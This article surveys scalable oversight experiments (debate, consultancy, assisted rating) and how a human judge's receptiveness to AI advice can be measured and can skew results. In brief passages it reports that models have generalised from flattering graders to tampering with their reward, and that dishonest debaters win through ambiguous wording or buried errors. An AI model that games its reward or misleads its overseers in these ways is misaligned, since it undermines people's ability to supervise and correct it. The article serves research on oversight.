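# How a Judge's Receptiveness to AI Affects Scalable Oversight Experiments

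## How oversight experiments use human judges

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more about a task than the people checking its work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as reliable supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, that stays effective after models have reached human level. Much of the research consists of experiments in which researchers give a person a question they cannot reliably answer alone, let one or more AIs supply answers, arguments or evidence, and record whether the person reaches the right verdict. The person is the judge (some papers write "overseer" or "rater"), and an AI whose output the judge sees before the verdict is an AI advisor.

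The verdict matters beyond the single question because developers train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to get high ratings from the second. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) worry that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure teaches the model to sound truthful. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) add in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that models have generalised from flattering the grader to tampering with their own reward.

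Some groups have begun to use oversight protocols in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on the verdicts of an AI judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether debate helps a weak judge put better reward labels on a stronger model's answers (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). Most experiments with human judges do not train the AI. They measure how good the verdicts are and treat that as a proxy for how good a training signal the verdicts would make.

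### One question, four protocols

Suppose the question is why a lighthouse keeper in a short story puts out the lamp on a stormy night. Answer A is that the keeper wants to hide the island from a raiding ship, and answer B is that the oil has run out. A is correct. Early in the story the keeper shakes the last drops from an oil can, which favours B, but a sentence ten pages later mentions three full barrels in the cellar. The AIs have read the story and the judge has not.

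In **debate**, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a training game in which one debater's win is the other's loss. Michael and colleagues ran it mainly with people standing in for the AIs. In their version, the judge reads the question and writes down a starting probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. In this example, the debater for B would quote the empty can. The judge comments or asks a question and updates the probabilities, then the debaters reply in turn, and the debater for A would bring up the barrels. After each round, the judge either takes a small penalty to continue or stops, and the final probabilities are the verdict.

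The format limited each debater to 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be verified quotation, so a round could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The judge saw neither speech until both were submitted, because a debater defending the wrong answer often takes longer to write. Later studies have tended to use simpler formats. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), each of the 369 judges analysed read one finished six-turn transcript about a detective mystery and named the culprit, without asking any questions.

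The hope behind debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues supported it with an analogy to complexity theory. With optimal play and a judge who can do only a limited (polynomial) amount of computation, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE, whereas direct judging settles only those in NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. PSPACE, which most theorists believe to be far larger, contains the problems a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly enormous time. The argument assumes an idealised judge, and Irving and colleagues say that whether a person can do the job is an empirical question.

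In **consultancy**, one AI argues for an assigned answer, which is usually set up to be correct half the time. Suppose the consultant is assigned B. It quotes the passage about the empty can, emphasizes how poor the keeper is, and leaves out the barrels. The judge can ask whether there was oil anywhere else, but only the consultant has read the story, and it can reply with something true but irrelevant. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round held as much argument as a round of debate.

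They used the coin toss to make consultancy a worst-case version of RLHF, with dishonesty built in, and to keep the two answers equally likely, as they are in debate, so that accuracies are comparable. A judge who always believes the consultant will therefore be right half the time. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this makes consultancy too easy to beat. Its basic structure is still familiar, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person's everyday acceptance of one model's answer to consultancy.

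In **open consultancy**, the AI argues for the answer it chooses itself. If it noticed the sentence about the barrels, it argues for A, and the judge is right to agree. If it missed that sentence, it argues just as fluently for B, by mistake rather than on instruction. Agreeing with the AI therefore works much better than in ordinary consultancy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions that came with a hidden article, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88% on them.

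Researchers use the term differently. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace it to a stricter protocol in which developers also train the AI to make its choice and justification convincing to the judge. Neither they nor Kenton and colleagues included that training. Bowman and colleagues studied a similar setup in which participants chatted freely with an assistant.

In the **assisted rater** setup, the judge grades a finished piece of AI output with help from an AI assistant. For example, a chatbot has written, "The keeper put out the lamp because the oil had run out," and the rater must mark the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The rater may have the story but no time to read it all. The assistant might show only the line about the barrels, or it might add its reasoning, a label ("inaccurate") and a confidence score.

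In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues ran this set-up on sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating. The researchers varied which of these pieces the raters saw. The choice of what to show raters matters. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, in which case the human adds nothing.

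### Making the judge know less

All four protocols need a judge who knows less than the AI and an experimenter who knows the truth. Hiding a text from the judge is the cleanest way to get both. Michael and colleagues used fictional stories, so general knowledge barely helped, and in 91% of debates the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%. Bowman and colleagues achieved something similar with a time limit, giving people five minutes with stories that take fifteen to thirty minutes to read.

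Kenton and colleagues object that hiding a text from the judge is an artificial handicap, because a superhuman AI would differ from its overseers in reasoning and skill as well as in what it has read. Their own experiments therefore included mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden text, and used weaker language models as judges. Model judges are inexpensive and available in a range of strengths, but experiments with them cannot show how people respond to an AI.

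Other experiments recruit judges who are not experts. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that demand specialist knowledge, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known technologies in front of laypeople. When the topics are real, judges may already have opinions about them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues made use of this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruiting judges with mainstream and with sceptical views on COVID-19 and comparing the two groups.

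Many of these designs are based on sandwiching, a proposal Ajeya Cotra made in 2021. The researcher picks a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts, has the participants oversee the model without expert help, and brings in the experts (or an answer key) only at the end. Whether the model is better than the participants depends on who takes part. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks, one participant out of five did far better unaided than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. Both of these participants also beat the model, so the researchers left them out of the results.

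These studies mainly measure accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known truth. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the judge's accuracy without help, the AI's accuracy alone, or the accuracy of a judge who can read the whole text.

Most studies also record confidence. Carro and colleagues asked for an answer and a rating from 0 to 100 before the debate and again after it, which lets them see who moved and in which direction. Michael and colleagues built confidence into the judge's score:

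score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who continues twice scores about −0.42 if they end at 80% for the correct answer and about −2.42 if they end at 80% for the wrong one. Judges maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief and continuing only if they expect another round to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty.

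### The case for studying the judge

Early work on debate focused on the AI systems. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that many of the open questions were about people and that machine-learning researchers lacked the training to answer them. They thought debate would amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once someone points it out would reach answers beyond their unaided ability, while a judge who welcomes misleading evidence would teach the debaters to supply it. Their intuition was that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

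"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed debate experiments using only people, with human debaters openly playing the part of the AIs, because AI could not yet debate in ordinary language. For a task to be useful, the paper says, the false answer must be plausible, a full proof must be too long to fit into the debate, and the judge must be able to check something, which rules out debating a coin toss that only the debaters saw. One of the paper's informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, shows how much the judge can affect the result. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake.

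They outlined research on how good people are as judges by default, whether better judges can be selected or trained, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. An all-human experiment can address these questions, but it is less suited to studying how people react to an argument coming from a machine, since the judge knows that no machine is involved.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, notes in its *Cognitive Science* agenda that human judgments serve as training signals. These judgments may be systematically wrong because of idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, or moral blind spots. AISI asks researchers to study, among other problems, whether raters who have AI helpers tend to ignore the help or "follow it slavishly". It measures both failings against the best use a rater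 could make of the help, given how accurate it is. By that standard, agreeing with an assistant nearly every time is sensible if the assistant is nearly always right.

Irving (2025), in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer with some randomness. If the errors are only random, asking enough questions can correct for them, but repetition does not remove systematic errors, which is why they get particular attention. Irving therefore considers a weaker assumption, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and looks for protocols that stay safe when it holds. Choosing μ is difficult because debaters trained to win may steer towards the questions people get wrong, so a low error rate on everyday questions guarantees little. Irving wants assumptions about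 people that experiments can verify.

AISI also asks for trials of whole protocols with human participants. Earlier human debates at OpenAI exposed flaws that researchers had not found through theory. For example, dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous wording or burying the error in a long argument. AISI wants to know, among other things, whether small changes to a protocol's input produce large changes in its output.

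The result of an oversight experiment depends partly on who the judges are, because people differ in how readily they believe an AI. Suppose two judges read the same consultancy transcript. One uses a chatbot every day, has rarely caught it in a mistake, and accepts the evidence the consultant presents. The other once relied on a citation that a chatbot had made up, and wants to know what evidence the consultant left out. Training may not remove this difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may assume the model is competent, because they wouldn't expect anyone to pay them to evaluate it otherwise. When a study finds 70% accuracy under one protocol and 60% under another, some of that ten-point difference could come from how receptive the judges were to AI.

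## What receptiveness is and how it is measured

Receptiveness is a judge's readiness to move toward an AI's answer because it comes from that AI, apart from the merits of what the AI says. Suppose that in the lighthouse example the consultant argues for answer A and writes that there was plenty of oil in the cellar, without quoting the story. The judge can't check this. Of two judges who started from the same opinion and followed the argument equally well, the more receptive one takes the consultant's word for it and picks A, while the other stays with B.

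The definition compares what a judge does with what the same judge would have done if the same words had come from another source, such as a person or an unsigned note. The choice of source matters because, when the comparison is with an unsigned note, someone who believes almost anybody can count as receptive to AI, even if they would have believed a human consultant just as readily. Researchers who study algorithm aversion and appreciation ask more narrowly whether people give a machine's advice more or less weight than a person's.

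A judge can read a transcript for the first time only once, so researchers cannot observe both halves of the comparison in one judge on one question. They have to estimate receptiveness from groups of judges who saw different things, or from one judge's behaviour over many questions.

### Trust, prior belief and skill

Reliance is the observable act of adopting the AI's answer. Receptiveness is one possible reason a judge does this. Other possible reasons are that the judge found the argument sound, or wanted to finish the session and collect the payment.

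Trust is closer to receptiveness. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences whether people rely on automation but doesn't determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or doing so isn't worth the effort.

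The other often-cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, is that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions in a simple model in which this willingness results from weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. For example, a judge might think a chatbot is fairly reliable but still be unwilling to risk a bonus by relying on it. Receptiveness is closer to the willingness than to the attitude, though it covers only the acceptance of answers.

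Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. A common one is the twelve-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Another, the Trust in Automation questionnaire, covers six aspects, including how competent and predictable the system seems, what the respondent thinks its developers intend, and how inclined the respondent is to trust in general.

Self-reported trust in an AI can predict how much people rely on it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients with help from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The rating correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer on the next problem where they disagreed with it. Those figures overstate how well the rating predicts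 an individual's behaviour, because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the responses at each trust level before correlating them, which averages away most of the variation between people. They also cite earlier studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance. A rating of one particular AI, taken just before the decision, seems to predict reliance better than a personality score.

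Stated preferences can fail entirely to predict how much people rely on AI advice. In Kornowicz and Thommes's *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), 216 people predicted heart disease and football results with advice from a machine-learning model. Participants who could choose their model tended to prefer one whose input variables an expert and an algorithm had picked together. Those assigned a model at random relied equally on all the models.

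Prior belief is what the judge thinks about the question before hearing from any AI. It can produce the same verdict as receptiveness. But a judge who is already sure that the oil ran out will lean toward B even when the consultant argues for A, whereas a receptive judge will lean toward whichever answer the consultant argues for. An experimenter can therefore separate the two effects by assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss, provided there are enough questions.

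Receptiveness also differs from skill at judging arguments. A skilled judge and a receptive judge both accept the AI's answer when the AI is right and argues well. Their verdicts differ when the AI is wrong, because the skilled judge notices that the consultant never answered the question about other oil. A person can be both skilled and receptive, or neither.

Psychologists already use the word "receptiveness" for openness to opposing views. *Why Won't You Listen to Me?* (Minson et al., 2020) developed an 18-item questionnaire to measure it. A later paper by Minson and Chen, described in the Shorenstein Center's *New study on receptiveness to opposing views*, defines it as a willingness to seek out, consider and evaluate contrary opinions fairly impartially. People with high scores chose to take in proportionally more material from senators of the opposing party, reported less mind wandering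 during a speech they disagreed with, and rated policy arguments on both sides more even-handedly. The scale could be useful in a study of debate, but it measures how people respond to content that contradicts their views, whoever it comes from, rather than their receptiveness to AI. Someone with a high score might be an excellent debate judge and still give no weight to an AI's unsupported claims, and someone with a low score might believe whatever a chatbot says on non-political topics.

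### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far advice moves people, called the judge-advisor system. Researchers commonly trace it to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, then sees an advisor's answer and gives a final answer. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews this research. The advisor was originally another person, but the procedure does not require a human advisor.

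When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 1 means the judge adopted it, and 0.5 means the judge went halfway. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a judge who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and hears from an advisor that it was 1830. If the judge's final answer is 1885, the weight is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75, or about 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so this answer is off by 16 years, whereas a weight of 0.5 would have put the judge within two years of the truth.

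The average weight in Yaniv's first experiment was also 0.27. Thirty students, acting as judges, estimated the dates of 15 historical events, saw a randomly chosen answer from an earlier participant (the advisor) for each, and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The advisors were about as accurate as the judges, so equal weighting would have been sensible, yet 28 of the 30 judges gave the advice an average weight below 0.5. The average pooled across later experiments is closer to 0.4.

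Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) also found it when measuring weight, and separately measured how much people would pay for advice. Yaniv's explanation is that judges know their own reasons but can only guess at the advisor's. The students whose first answers were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the others gave it 0.33, as we would expect if people with more reasons of their own hold on to them more firmly. If that explanation is right, judges in oversight experiments should discount advice less than Yaniv's students did, because the experimenter has made sure they know very little. Judges also have to guess less about the advisor's reasons when an AI states them.

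A low weight on advice is weak evidence that something is wrong with the judge. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight would have been about 0.44, which was 0.17 above the actual average. But raising every weight by 0.17 would have made the final answers only 3% to 6% more accurate, because hearing the advice had already brought most of the gain. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, adds that people bring to the laboratory habits from a world where trusting too easily can do them great harm.

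### What the weight leaves out

The formula becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. If a judge says 1832, the advisor says 1830 and the judge settles on 1828, the weight is 2. If the judge settles on 1835, it is −1.5. When the advice equals the first answer, the formula divides by zero. In Yaniv's experiment, over 95% of final answers fell between the first answer and the advice. When an answer falls outside that range, researchers often set its weight to 0 or 1. This hides judges who move away from an AI's advice because it comes from an AI, which a study of receptiveness should detect.

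The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the judge's first answer. Yaniv found that it fell with distance, mostly among better-informed judges. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments with finer gradations of distance. The weight was low for very distant advice and also for very close advice, because people who receive very close advice often keep their first answer. Two groups of judges with the same attitude to an advisor can therefore show different weights because their first answers differ.

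A third difficulty is that the same average can describe different behaviour. An average weight of 0.3 could come from ten judges who each move 30% of the way, or from three who adopt the advice outright and seven who ignore it. Himmelstein (2022) argued that some people choose between their own answer and the advice while others average the two, and that the zeros from people who keep their own answer pull the mean down. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 responses from 49 studies with a two-stage model. A judge first declines, adopts or compromises, and a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. Compromise was the most common choice overall, but declining was more common in some studies, and full adoption was fairly rare. The difference matters for oversight because a judge who sometimes adopts an answer outright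 poses a different problem from one who always moves a little.

Rebholz and colleagues propose replacing the ratio with a regression fitted to all the answers at once, with the final answer as the outcome and the first answer and the advice as predictors. The coefficient on the advice then serves as the weight, and it can vary from person to person. This avoids dividing by small distances.

Whichever formula is used, the weight a judge gives to advice depends partly on the merits of the advice. In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to the judge's first answer or subtracting it. Judges gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the true date than to advice that pointed away from it. When the advice was a middle distance from their first answer, the better-informed judges gave it a weight of 0.33 if it pointed toward the true date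 and 0.23 if it pointed away, presumably because the better number reminded them of something they knew. An AI's argument has many more merits that a judge can recognise than a bare date does, so a high weight might mean only that the AI argued well.

### Questions with two answers

Most oversight experiments ask the judge to choose between two answers, so the judge can't move partway toward the consultant's answer. If the judge gives probabilities instead, the weight still roughly works. A judge who puts 40% on B, hears the consultant argue for B and ends at 70% has moved half of the distance to certainty. This calculation assumes the consultant is 100% sure of B, which may overstate its confidence.

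The more common approach is to count switches. Srinivasan and Thomason look only at the problems where the judge's first answer differs from the AI's. Their switch rate is the share of these disagreements in which the judge changes to the AI's answer. Over-reliance is the switch rate among disagreements where the AI is wrong, and under-reliance is the share of disagreements where the AI is right but the judge does not switch, out of all those where the AI is right.

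Suppose a judge answers 100 questions and disagrees with the AI on 40 of them:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge switches to the AI's answer | 15 | 6 |
| Judge keeps the first answer | 10 | 9 |

The switch rate is 21 out of 40, or 52.5%. Over-reliance is 6 out of 15 and under-reliance is 10 out of 25, so both are 40%. Some papers report the complements of these last two rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "relative AI-reliance" for the share of possible helpful switches that the judge made (15 out of 25) and "relative self-reliance" for the share of possible justified refusals that the judge made (9 out of 15). Both are 60% for this judge.

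All of these figures need a first answer from the judge, but many oversight experiments do not collect one, or collect it from judges who can only guess. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes using a control group without AI instead. If 40% of unaided people choose A, and 70% choose it when the AI recommends it, the recommendation has raised the share by 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, an acceptance rate of 50%. This method gives a rate for the group but cannot identify which members are receptive.

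### Discrimination and criterion

The switch rate depends both on how well a judge tells right AI answers from wrong ones and on how easily the judge accepts AI answers in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates the two. It assumes that the judge finds each AI answer convincing to some degree and accepts every answer above a threshold. Right answers tend to be more convincing than wrong ones, but some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones.

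Let H, the hit rate, be the share of right AI answers that the judge accepts, and F, the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination: the distance between the two distributions in units of their common standard deviation. A judge with d′ = 0 accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. The second, c, is the criterion, the position of the threshold. It is zero for a judge who leans neither way, negative for one who accepts too readily and positive for one who demands a lot of evidence. The judge in the table has H = 0.6 and F = 0.4, which gives d′ of about 0.51 and c = 0. This person is not very good at spotting the AI's errors and has no general lean toward accepting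 or rejecting what it says.

A judge who accepts ten out of ten right answers has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total, so H becomes 10.5/11, or about 0.95. The same paper defines a hit as catching an error in the AI's work, so a judge who accepts too much has a positive c. Comparing c across papers therefore requires checking how each one defines a hit.

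Receptiveness resembles the criterion, c, because both concern how readily a judge accepts an answer, whatever its quality. "Beyond AI advice" similarly interprets c as a general tendency to take the AI's advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that two AI systems can leave people equally accurate while shifting the amount of evidence they require, and that the usual outcome measures, accuracy and the rate of agreement, will not show this shift.

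A judge may have a low threshold for reasons unrelated to the source, such as tiredness or instructions that made rejecting a right answer sound worse than accepting a wrong one. Only the part of the threshold that would change if the same words came from another source counts as receptiveness, so measuring it takes at least two conditions that differ in the source. Receptiveness can also lower d′, because a judge who has decided to believe the AI may stop reading the evidence and then cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

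The theory deals better with prior belief if the judge classifies the case as A or B, with the AI's output as one input, instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the judge's best strategy is then to use two thresholds, one for each answer the AI might give. When the AI answers A, the judge should need less evidence of their own to choose A, and when it answers B, they should need more. A prior belief in A lowers both thresholds, while receptiveness widens the gap between them. That gap is probably the closest match in signal detection theory to the definition of receptiveness, although it includes any effect of the AI's arguments unless the AI gives only its answer.

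### Three hard cases

Suppose a judge already thinks the oil ran out, and the consultant then argues for that same answer, B. The weight of advice is undefined, the switch rate excludes the case, and "Biased Minds Meet Biased AI" notes that one cannot infer reliance from it. The judge may still be highly receptive, because receptiveness is a readiness to switch and here the judge had nothing to switch to.

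The AI may also have changed the judge's confidence without changing the verdict. Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to the judge's own answer raised confidence the most, even when the judge left the answer unchanged. In an oversight experiment, a consultant might raise a judge's confidence in B from 60% to 95%. That is a large change, and under a scoring rule like the one Michael and colleagues used, the judge will be penalized heavily if B is wrong. Recording only the chosen answer would not capture this change, so it is worth also recording confidence before and after the advice.

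A judge may change their answer because of a good argument. For example, the consultant for A quotes the sentence about the three barrels, the interface marks the quotation as genuine, and the judge switches from B to A. This is justified reliance, but it involves hardly any receptiveness, because the quotation would have been just as convincing from an anonymous source. If the consultant had merely asserted that there were barrels, the judge would have had to take its word. Debate and consultancy transcripts contain both verified quotations and unsupported assertions, often in the same paragraph. Receptiveness should therefore have less influence on the judge in a protocol with more verified quotation, other things being equal.

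Some experiments suggest that the argument for a verdict can have little effect on whether people accept it. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true) before and after feedback from a supposed AI fact-checker. In one condition, the feedback was only a verdict, which was wrong half the time, and more than half of people moved toward it. Adding a plausible or an absurd explanation changed how often people accepted the verdict, but this effect was often smaller than the effect of the verdict itself.

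Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, varied whether moral advice included reasons and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing. When ChatGPT gave reasons, 70% of those it advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those it advised not to. Without the reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The moral advisor had about the same influence, with or without reasons.

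So these people were receptive to ChatGPT in the broad sense, but no more than to the other advisor. Moral dilemmas are a special case, because they have no answer key and people may be glad of anyone who will settle them. Among people who followed advice that came with reasons, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought the same text came from the moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6), so the label influenced how good the argument seemed. This matters for oversight because a judge who sincerely reports that an argument persuaded them may be wrong about why, and asking judges for their reasons will not cleanly separate receptiveness from merit.

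**A judge may defer because the AI's record justifies it.** This judge knows that the AI has been right on most questions of this kind and accepts its answer without weighing the argument. The judge is receptive by the definition, since they move toward the answer because it came from the AI. Calling them receptive doesn't imply that they are making a mistake, and here they are behaving sensibly. Lee and See make the corresponding point about trust, which can exceed, fall short of, or match a system's capabilities.

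Signal detection theory gives a way to work out how much receptiveness the record warrants. "Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed" states the rule for a person hunting errors. Turned round for a judge who accepts or rejects answers, and with both kinds of mistake equally costly, it reduces to

β* = P(AI wrong) / P(AI right)

The judge should accept the AI's answer if their own evidence is at least β* times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues' open consultant was 88% accurate, so β* is 0.12/0.88, or about 0.14. The judge should overrule it only on evidence that is more than seven times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. In ordinary consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the AI argues for, so β* is 1 and the judge should give no weight to the AI's choice of answer.

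An AI is less reliable than usual on the questions where a competent judge disagrees with it, so its overall accuracy is not always the right figure for P(AI right). If the judge alone is right 60% of the time and the two make their mistakes independently, an AI with 88% accuracy is right in about 83% of their disagreements. Judges who know more should defer less, so a researcher who measures over-reliance against a single standard will misjudge some of them.

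A judge may also defer to the AI in an experiment because of their experience with other AIs. Someone whose chatbot at home is nearly always right has good reason to believe it, and may apply the same low threshold for belief in a consultancy experiment where the AI lies half the time. Whether this is the judge's error depends on what the experimenter told them about the consultant, but the effect on measured accuracy is the same either way.

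## Attitudes toward machine advice: aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Most judges come to an oversight experiment with some opinion of machines. Psychologists have studied how such opinions affect people's use of advice, and their best-known findings seem to contradict each other. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough attention to contrary evidence. The experiments that established these ideas all predate chatbots, and much of the disagreement between them comes from differences in what participants had to do.

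### Abandoning a model after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the usual reference on the subject, reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and used facts from real MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

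People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 83% of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. If we count only the people who saw the model do better, the effect remains significant in three of the four studies.

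Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to how people react to mistakes. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen the model make predictions. People's confidence in their own predictions fell much less after they saw their own, larger errors (from 2.70 to 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance).

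The result is narrower than the name "algorithm aversion" suggests, because it concerns what people do after seeing an algorithm err. Participants who had seen no predictions chose the model more often than themselves. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point this out and complain that later papers cite the work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. Participants also had to use the model for all ten predictions or not at all. Someone who rejects the model on those terms might still move considerably toward its answer if they could combine it with their own.

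### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues used the judge-advisor procedure. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Half read that the number was the average guess of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from people.

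The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making, to predict the attractiveness result. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight, but people gave it less.

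These experiments come close to measuring receptiveness, since only the stated source of the advice changed. People moved an extra 12% to 16% of the distance to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. But the advice was only a number, and the human alternative was a crowd of ordinary participants rather than an expert. Logg and colleagues also cut weights off at 0 and 1, which hides any movement away from the advice.

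An older experiment is closer to consultancy because it used arguments. Dijkstra and colleagues found in 1998 that people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human. In a follow-up, people still preferred the system's arguments after seeing it make mistakes, so seeing errors does not always produce aversion.

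### Errors of omission and commission

Research on automation bias began with cockpits and control rooms, where the worry was that people would believe machines too readily. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. The students without the aid performed better.

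People with such an aid make two kinds of error. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the lighthouse example, a judge makes this error by never asking about other oil because the consultant didn't mention any. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. The judge would make this error by reading a verified quotation about three full barrels and still accepting that the oil ran out.

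In *Automation*, which reports a similar comparison, people without the aid faced the same events but did not miss them in the same way. This rules out general carelessness on long, dull tasks as the explanation for errors of omission. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error, so whether it helps overall depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are.

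None of this shows that people favour machines over other advisors. Skitka and colleagues compared having an aid with having none, and a human co-pilot who was nearly always right might have made people just as inattentive. Automation bias describes a failure to check, which can have many causes, so a judge can show it without being receptive to AI in particular.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

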